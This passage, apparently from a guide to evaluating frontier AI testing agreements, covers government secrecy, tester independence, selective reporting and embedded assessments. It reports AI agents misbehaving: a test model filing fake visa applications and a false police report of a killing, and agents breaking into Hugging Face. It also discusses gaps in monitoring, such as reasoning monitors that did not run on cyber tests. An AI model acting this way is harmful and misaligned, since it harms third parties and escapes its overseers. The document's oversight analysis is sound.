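The earliest case concerned CAISI's press release of 5 May on its new testing agreements. White House officials told CAISI to take the release down while they completed the June executive order, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Edwards (2026) had already summarised the release's main points, including the count of 40 evaluations, in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. An evaluator can't rely on a trade journalist to do this every time and should save a dated copy of every public page.

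The same report, from the week after President Trump signed the order, described a more serious restriction. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect, though CAISI continued to test models for internal use. The report's sources were anonymous, and the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work without confirming or denying the instruction. Some officials saw the halt as part of a contest over who controls model evaluation, so security may not have been the only motive.

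Later events are consistent with the report. The Associated Press found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. By then the halt had lasted about five months, although officials had finished the order's testing framework in August.

When the White House announced the framework on 3 August, it did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would begin using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A day later, Axios cited three people who said that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Officials went over the framework with industry that same day, and uninvited companies still did not know what was in it.

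The five senators who requested an unclassified account in August wanted it within 30 days. They anticipated a security objection by allowing for "a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk. Their offer is a good model for an evaluator's own request because it removes the easiest reason for refusing to answer at all. But the letter covered the framework and the limits on access to advanced models, so even a full reply might not have explained why CAISI had stopped publishing.

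### The freedom-of-information case

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to list each document they withheld and their grounds for withholding it. If only part of a document was secret, it asked them to describe how much was secret and how that material was spread through the text. American lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 court case, and an evaluator could usefully ask a developer for one.

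Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) set out its argument in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, which was that the government was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement later that month. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

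On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a little-known site's summary of the government's letter and index, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of an executive order. The other 28 records, which run to 46 pages, are emails and one letter telling AI developers which partners could have early access to a covered model. The government argued that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

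The messages about partners in the index begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently approving early access before they had finished writing the rules. Developers received these messages and presumably still have them, so an evaluator could also ask them for copies. The index lists no record described as terms for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them.

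The government's reasons for secrecy involve both its own interests and the developers'. It withheld the framework by citing national security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice. For the messages, it also claimed commercial confidentiality because it had drawn the partners from customer lists that developers submitted.

The national-security claim fits poorly with earlier accounts. The national-security exemption protects classified information, but in September TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* described the framework as unclassified and the test that identifies covered models as classified. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson had said that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified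 material to everyone. Officials may have classified the text later, or reporters may have misunderstood its status. An evaluator could ask who classified the framework and when, since officials should be able to answer without revealing its contents.

### The security case for secrecy

There are real security reasons to withhold some of this evidence. According to Mondaq, the executive order followed the arrival of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. A report on which systems such a model can break into would help attackers if it were published before the owners had fixed them. A list of partners with early access would also show hackers where to look for a powerful model that most people cannot yet use.

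Publishing the tests can spoil them. Developers may train on widely circulated questions, intentionally or not, and a model can then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

Testers can publish results while keeping the test questions secret. In late October, Scale AI released a chemistry test developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the test has 600 questions and that Scale had tried it on roughly 30 models, the best of which scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale published these findings but kept the test data private, while CAISSI's own assessments remained unpublished. Who may publish can therefore depend as much on which partner controls the results as on how dangerous the results are.

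The security argument is strong for transcripts of successful attacks and for the questions in a classified test. It is much weaker for the number of models tested, the access level, and whether the tester recommended changes. The date of a test could reveal an unannounced model, but the tester could publish the date after the launch. All seven pages of the framework may be too sensitive to release, though a procedure for voluntary testing would normally contain some harmless administrative text. A judge can read the pages in private and decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

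An evaluation is still possible when the records are classified, because auditors with security clearance could read them and publish only their conclusions. Without such auditors, an incident is hard to interpret. TecnoAndroid noted that after an OpenAI model broke into the company Hugging Face, outsiders could not tell whether officials had failed to complete a review, used outdated tests or skipped a check.

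### What UK AISI still publishes

UK AISI continued to publish through the summer of 2026, though much of its output concerned testing in general. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (23 July 2026) announced a best-practice guide by an international network of ten members, including the United States. It also mentioned the institute's new *Engineering Playbook* and linked to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These documents can help an evaluator judge whether UK AISI tests competently, but judging an agreement also requires records of particular models.

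In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a little of that information in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not have Anthropic's latest model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* identified the missing model as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete's letter disclosed more than the minister told Parliament in January, which suggests that a committee may learn more than a member who asks a written question.

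The gap may not have been Anthropic's choice alone. Mint, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. An evaluator who recorded only that Anthropic had withheld a model would miss the White House's apparent role, so the inventory should also note who asked for a restriction.

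### Demands for incident reports

Logs of what models do after a test are usually the hardest evidence to obtain, because only the developer has them. In October the White House began to demand part of this information. Its Super Intelligence Force, a working group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said companies must report security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. The group called this a national-security duty and said it was not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios story.

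The statement followed incidents at Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public State Department form. The department processed none of them. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* added that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, and that the company had detected the incidents only in late September. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, as the developer in the invented inventory does, it would have lost the record of the May application by then.

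When coded as a commitment, the White House demand sets a firm duty but leaves nearly everything else vague. The group warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but it named no penalty and no way to check compliance. The demand also covers incidents rather than tests, so a developer could meet it in full without submitting a model to CAISSI.

Incident reports could still show an evaluator which harms the testers failed to anticipate, if the evaluator is allowed to read them. Clayton asked Anthropic for "immediate and full transparency" towards the public as well as those affected. Anthropic published a report confirming several of the incidents but did not name the systems involved. To match an incident to a test, an evaluator would have to get the system's name from Anthropic or the government.

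## Examine how the testers were chosen and paid

Complete test records can still mislead if the testers had a reason to go easy on the developer. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalled testers telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

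An evaluator can't see what a tester left out of a report, but can find out what reasons the tester had to leave things out. This means asking who chose the tester, who pays it, who can end the relationship, and what the tester would lose by submitting an adverse report. The answers depend on how the tester got the job.

| Who chooses the tester | Who usually pays | Who can end the relationship | What the tester may lose by an adverse report |
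|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, or donors if the tester takes no fee | The developer | The next contract, early access to models, free use of them |
| A government body | Taxpayers | The government and, under a voluntary agreement, the developer | Access to the next model, political support |
| The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, or whoever keeps the list | The next contract, but not its place on the list |
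| Nobody, because a random draw assigns testers | Ideally a central fund | Whoever runs the draw | Little, unless the developer can leave the scheme |

Private testers mostly work under the first arrangement. The Associated Press pointed out that developers can limit these testers' access and stop using them. Developers also decide whether to invite an outside tester at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found similar phrases in the companies' safety frameworks. They warn that developers may commission one-off reviews mainly when they expect good results. That would make the published record look too favourable even if every tester were honest.

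CAISI and UK AISI are the main examples of the second arrangement, but a government can also choose a private tester. The American institute made Scale AI its first independent outside tester, with the government helping to create the benchmarks and Scale running the tests. Developers don't choose the tester in this case, but the tester can still have ties to them. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, and Meta competes with the other developers whose models Scale might test.

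Approved lists of testers are newer. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit competent AI testers, and the AI Verify Foundation (2026) named PwC and Resaro among the interested firms. California has passed a law creating a registry. A list can keep out incompetent testers, but a developer may still pick the most lenient tester on it.

No AI testing agreement appears to use random assignment. Several people have proposed changing only how testers are paid. Tech Policy Press published a plan for developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Anthropic has endorsed pooling too, according to Jefferson Public Radio. With a fund, no single developer could punish a tester by withholding its fee. But a developer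 could still refuse to give the tester access again, and a fund controlled by the developers' association might be reluctant to support a tester that had upset all of them.

### What testers disclose about money and ties

The non-profit METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and decides its own research methods, but a reviewer who asked only about fees would miss its other ties to the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that it gets access to unreleased models and uses company products without paying for all the computing power. METR acknowledged that these benefits give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people who worked on the assessment had close personal relationships with company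 staff.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, asks some companies to cover its costs and works for others unpaid. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applies, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can point out confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove a finding because it is unfavourable. These are good terms, but SecureBio plans to publish its own reports on pre-release tests "when necessary and helpful", so some tests may not lead to a public report.

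Good terms also don't give a tester much bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. It could have refused the work, but then the public would have had one fewer test, and no law would have delayed the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

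The consulting firm Accenture has a different kind of tie. In September 2026 Anthropic chose it for the first embedded partnership, which gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. The companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. Accenture could lose both relationships over an adverse report, so an evaluator would want to know how much each is worth.

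### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of testing organisations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In September 2026 it published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with five conditions for testers who work inside a developer:

1. Testers should be "meaningfully independent" and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings. They should also disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.
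2. Each developer should use several testing organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Testers should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and developers should get only a time-limited chance to redact sensitive material.
4. Testers need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering findings.
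5. Testers should get the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees who do comparable work.

Accenture's arrangement appears to break the first condition, unless its other work for Anthropic is too small to count as "significant", a term the signatories did not define. The fourth condition comes closest to addressing the worry Bauer-Kahan described, but it protects a tester's funding and doesn't guarantee access to the next model. All five conditions let the developer choose the tester.

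The forum's older standard, AEF-1 (December 2025), includes a checklist that testers fill in and publish. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in it. The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the test, so it misses people who left the developer last month, recently consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

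Bak-Coleman gives real examples. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one member of the team was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the checklist's question was "No". He links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required. Another example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded tester that same month, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard's rule against financial control covers only the company under test. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to testing organisations can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which matters for non-profits that rely on donations to avoid taking developers' money.

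In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the forum's twelve members, their funders and the AI industry. He concludes that these testers are "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. He documents ties and loopholes, but no case of a tester softening a finding because of them. Where such ties exist, an evaluator should compare the tester's drafts, data and final report.

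### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that testers' reports depend on how they are chosen and paid comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain plants to get a yearly audit and send the results to its environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

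The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, as "back-checks". In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

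Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the figure in the back-checks was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the new rules changed how individual auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

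Plants in the new system also polluted less. Independent teams measured emissions at the end and found that pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Much of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, probably because they had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate information.

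The experiment can't fully separate the effects of assignment, pay and back-checks because every plant in the new system got all three. Back-checks alone might have been enough to make the auditors report accurately, even if the plants had still chosen them, or the fixed fee might have mattered most because it covered the cost of measuring properly. Testing every combination of the three would have required eight groups of about 59 plants each, which might have been too few to detect modest differences. Accuracy pay started later than the rest, so the researchers could compare the periods before and after it, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks.

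The Gujarat results aren't evidence that an AI testing agreement will work if it copies only one of these parts, such as pooled payment. The setting also differs, because Gujarat's plants were legally required to be audited, whereas a developer can leave a voluntary agreement if it dislikes the tester it is randomly assigned. A second team can measure a chimney again fairly easily, but to repeat an AI test it needs the same checkpoint and settings, which the developer holds.

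### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Siegel-Singh compared AI audits with bond ratings. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, borrowers could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted.

An earlier change in who paid for ratings gives cleaner evidence than the crisis. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied it in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). In the early 1970s, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, and its ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer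 had the most to gain from a generous rating.

Before 2008, rating agencies' lenient standards may have been a bigger problem than issuers shopping around for ratings. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made from bundles of debt. Those with top ratings from two agencies defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. The opposite would be expected if issuers had simply hidden the bad ratings. The agencies had apparently loosened their standards to keep up with each other, which the researchers call catering. An evaluator of AI testing who looks only for suppressed reports would miss catering, because lenient testers produce no bad reports to suppress. It is also worth checking whether a tester has made its tests easier to pass over time.

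The comparison between rating agencies and AI testers fails in three ways. Rating agencies earn fees from the issuers they rate, but METR takes no fees and depends on developers for access. Ratings share a scale, so an issuer can easily tell which agency is more generous, whereas a developer can't replace a strict biology test with a lenient cybersecurity test. Many investors will only buy rated bonds, so an issuer needs a rating from some agency, while an AI developer can drop a strict tester and release the model without any outside report.

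Leniency is probably also harder to detect in AI testing. Bonds eventually default or get repaid, and researchers can use those outcomes to check the rating agencies' judgments. A model that causes no disaster in its first year may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

### The arithmetic of choosing among reports

A developer's control over publication also matters when several equally good testers score the safety of the same model. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, so each score is right on average. If the developer publishes only the most favourable score, the published score will be too high on average, because the developer has selected the error that most favours the model.

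If two testers have errors X and Y, the larger error equals (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. The first term averages zero. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, X − Y has a standard deviation of √2. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second term, and therefore the larger error, averages ½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π, or about 0.56. The largest error averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, with three testers and about 1.16 with five.

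The table applies these figures to a model with a true safety score of 60, a pass mark of 65 and testers whose errors have a standard deviation of five points.

| Reports the developer can choose from | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Average published score | Chance that the published score reaches 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 64.2 | 40% |
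| 5 | 1.16 | 65.8 | 58% |

With five reports to choose from, a model that deserves to fail will usually appear to pass, although no tester did anything wrong.

Real testers often use similar tasks, so they share some of their errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the overstatement is multiplied by √0.5, so for three reports it falls from 0.85 to 0.60. But publishing all three reports would not remove the errors they share.

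The normal distribution is also a poor fit for tests of dangerous abilities because it makes overestimates and underestimates equally likely. Testers are probably more likely to miss an ability than to find one that doesn't exist, so the most alarming report may well be the most accurate. A developer that publishes only the most reassuring report could mislead readers by more than the table shows.

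An evaluator who knows how many reports exist can correct for the developer's choice of which to show or, better, ask to read them all. Evaluators usually don't know the number. It helps to ask the developer for a list of every outside test it commissioned, including unfinished ones, and then ask the testers whether the list is complete.

Such a list won't show whether a developer chose a lenient tester from the start. If three testers differ consistently in strictness and the developer knows their records, it can hire the most lenient one and publish the only report that exists. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, but such terms would also have to restrict who chooses the first tester.

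### Warning signs

The most obvious warning sign is a developer that drops testers after adverse reports. One such case means little, because the tester may have been slow or too expensive, or the developer may have needed different skills, but a pattern is more informative. Suppose ten testers wrote favourable reports and six wrote adverse ones, and the developer rehired nine of the ten but only two of the six. If rehiring had nothing to do with the reports, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur only about 4% of the time. The evaluator should then ask why the developer did not rehire each of the other four testers who wrote adverse reports, and ask for any messages from the time that support its reasons.

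Developers can also punish a tester without dropping it. They might give it less time with the next model, withdraw its access to versions without safeguards, or move it to a less sensitive subject. An evaluator should therefore compare both the list of testers and their terms before and after an adverse report. It is also a bad sign if a developer brings in a second tester only after seeing the first one's draft, or offers a member of the testing team a job before the report is finished.

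In March 2026 METR examined the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic still let METR return for the November assessment, which is some evidence that an unflattering report need not end a tester's relationship with a developer. However, METR is one of the best-known testers, and dropping a smaller organisation might attract less attention.

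### Government testers by the same standard

Government testers don't depend on developers for their pay, but a voluntary agreement still lets a developer refuse them access to its next model. Their own government can also take away their funding, leadership or independence.

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Serious investigations can be expensive. When the non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, their AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in model use, according to Charnock and colleagues. That would be 4% of CAISSI's annual budget. A tester with so little money may have to rely on developers for free computing or technical help, and an evaluator should ask whether it does.

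The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has doubled as acting director. The Associated Press gave no reason for either departure, so neither can be attributed to a test result. But a director with so little job security might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the government.

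The same story, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could be true. An informal arrangement is especially hard to evaluate because there may be no document setting out who can edit, delay or stop a report. The pressure may not need to be explicit either, because a CAISSI report confirming that AI agents had misbehaved would contradict President Trump. In late September, Sanger reported, Trump was still calling such accounts a "HOAX" that his opponents were exploiting.

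UK AISI has more money, but the British government has other interests in the companies the institute tests, since its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI extend to public services. If a consulting firm tested a developer and had other business with it, that business would at least need checking against the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition. An evaluator should check the British government's dealings in the same way, and find out whether the officials who negotiate on public services can influence what the institute publishes.

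### The shortage of competent testers

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by saying they choose the testers because few organisations can do the work. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI testing for the British government, expects that people with enough expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies. Some tests also require security clearance, which shrinks the pool further.

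This is a good argument against excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer, and Charnock and colleagues agree that a blanket ban would be impractical. They suggest cooling-off periods before testers can join a company they assessed, and rotation so that the same people don't assess it every time. But cooling-off periods can deter recruits, and rotation means new testers have to learn the developer's systems. They therefore consider it especially important to disclose and manage conflicts. Disclosure is easy, but it doesn't remove a conflict such as a job offer.

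The shortage of qualified testers is a weaker argument for letting the developer choose. Suppose six organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, four of them have the necessary clearance, and one of the four recently worked for the developer. A government body could choose one of the remaining three or draw one at random. The developer could still object to a particular tester on security grounds, as long as it gave its reasons in writing and the evaluator could read them.

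If only one organisation is qualified, the evaluator should look at its terms rather than how it was chosen. A fixed fee paid in advance and guaranteed access to the next model would leave the tester with less to lose by reporting problems.

The pool of testers may also be larger than developers suggest. Anka Reuel, who studies AI testing at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can test models too. The expertise needed also depends on the subject. Testing a chatbot's effects on mental health requires different people from testing its hacking skills, and often no security clearance. A developer that cites a shortage of qualified testers should therefore be able to name the test, the skills it requires and the other testers it considered.

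## Check the developer's evidence independently

Even a well-chosen tester has to trust the developer about some facts, such as whether the model it tested is the one on sale. An evaluator can start with checks that anybody could carry out and turn to the developer only for questions those checks don't answer. Checks that involve the developer reveal more about the company, but they also give it more chances to influence the result.

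### Retest the released model

Evaluators depend least on the developer when they test the public model through an ordinary customer account. CAISI has done a version of this with ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, CAISI had early access to the system and tested it again after its release.

Suppose a system card reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A retester sends 300 such requests, and the model helps with 12 of them, or 4%. If the 99% figure applied to these requests, the retester should expect about three failures, and fewer than one in 10,000 such tests would produce 12 or more. Either the public model refuses less often than the card claims, or the retester's requests were harder than the developer's. The retester would need the developer's list of requests to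 find out which.

If the model refuses all 300 requests, the result is reassuring but limited. A model that helped with 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300. Attackers also keep rewording their requests until one works, so what they send isn't a random sample.

Retesting the public model can't check results from tests run with lowered safeguards, which OpenAI (2026) says include some outside cyber tests. If a card reports that a model broke into a practice network and the public version refuses to try, both results may be correct. Outsiders also can't retest models that the developer keeps internal. Developers can change a public model at any time, so the retester should record the date of every test.

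Even this check depends a little on the developer, because the company can close the retester's account. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal for "safe harbors" that would protect good-faith testers from suspension and lawsuits.

### Compare the system card with the tester's report

If the tester has published its own report, an evaluator can compare it with the system card and should note the checkpoint, the number of attempts and any caveat for each finding. Suppose a tester wrote, "The model completed 3 of 10 tasks and would probably have completed more with better tools." A card that gives only the 30% is accurate, but it omits the tester's view that better tools would probably have raised the figure.

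The comparison can also reveal missing subjects. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed outside assessments of long-running autonomous work, deception, scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions), laboratory planning and cyberattacks. An evaluator could check whether the system card and a tester's report each cover these subjects, then ask about any that are missing.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it reports testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. It also stated that testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Two different figures for o3 could therefore both be right if they describe different versions.

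If the developer reviewed both documents before publication, a close match between them is weaker evidence than it appears. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings, so the evaluator also needs the tester's draft.

### Have a second tester repeat the test

A second tester can catch the first one's mistakes, but before a release it depends on the developer for the same checkpoint and settings.

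Some disagreement between testers is normal. Suppose two testers each draw 200 tasks from the same large pool, and the model completes 62% of one set and 70% of the other. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap of eight points or more about 9% of the time. A gap this size isn't enough evidence to accuse either tester of running a bad test. With 1,000 tasks each, the same gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

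Tests are harder to repeat when they involve AI agents. Anka Reuel told NPR that moving from a model to a full system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, added that results may reveal little about behaviour outside the test setting. After repeating the original test, a second tester should therefore change the setting and check whether the finding still holds.

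Two testers can also agree and both be wrong about the product if the developer gave them the same checkpoint and then trained the model further.

### Get the remaining facts in writing

Outside testers cannot see some facts, such as whether the test questions were in the training data or how much of a model's internal use the company monitors. They can ask the developer to confirm these facts in writing. A signed answer may still be false, but a named person then has a reason to check it, and a regulator has a definite statement to enforce.

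According to Charnock and colleagues, METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report* about their models' capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring, and the answers included information that was not in public documents. The companies let METR publish without their approval. However, METR notes in the report that it left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell which conclusions are missing some of their support.

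In a later project at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research separated their own findings from the company's statements more clearly. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They reported this but said they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A tester with many such claims could list each one with who confirmed it, when, what evidence the tester saw, and which conclusion would change if the claim were false. If the report's main conclusion depends on one unverified claim, the tester should check that claim first.

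A true answer can mislead too. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its models' activity inside the company. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A small share can still include the most dangerous work. If agents took 10 million actions, 0.1% of them would be 10,000.

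Percentages also depend on test conditions. In METR's own research, monitors caught 80% of the behaviour they were looking for when they could read an agent's reasoning, but only 52% when they could not. A developer that reports a catch rate should therefore explain what the monitors could see and which activity it counted or left out.

Apollo Research, a testing organisation now working inside OpenAI, has a contract that bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi quotes the rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule stops a careless remark from becoming an official finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report. If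 Apollo disclosed a refusal, evaluators would at least know where to look.

### Interview staff and protect those who come forward

Staff can describe what documents leave out, such as which safety step people skip when a launch is close. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this argument in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying of employees, "They tell you what you're missing."

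How much an evaluator learns depends on who picks the interviewees. Suppose five of the 50 people who work on a safeguard know of a serious fault and would admit it if asked. An evaluator who interviews ten of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the developer picks the ten and avoids those five, the chance is zero, even if everyone interviewed answers honestly.

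OpenAI approves in advance which employees its assessors can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation can start. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. Asking may work for reaching an engineer with useful technical knowledge, but an employee who wants to report a manager probably won't come forward if the company hears about the conversation first.

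OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, which may have made staff more cautious. The company said they were dismissed for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the dismissals could deter staff either way, because employees may not know exactly when helping an assessor would break the policy.

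Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessment contracts should explicitly preserve whistleblowing rights and protect assessors from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that assessors can't see. Former employees are easier to reach without the company's help, though confidentiality agreements may still bind them and their knowledge goes out of date. A disclosure is one person's account, and that person may have a grievance, so an evaluator should look for a document or a second witness before relying on it.

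### Embedded assessments

Embedded assessments, which give assessors employee-like access, can answer the most questions but require the most cooperation. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy institute GovAI, published a detailed plan for such assessments, organised around seven design questions.

| Design question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
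| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can reach, model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously, with flexible reviews as a stopgap |
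| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Scheduled reviews until continuous ones are possible, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
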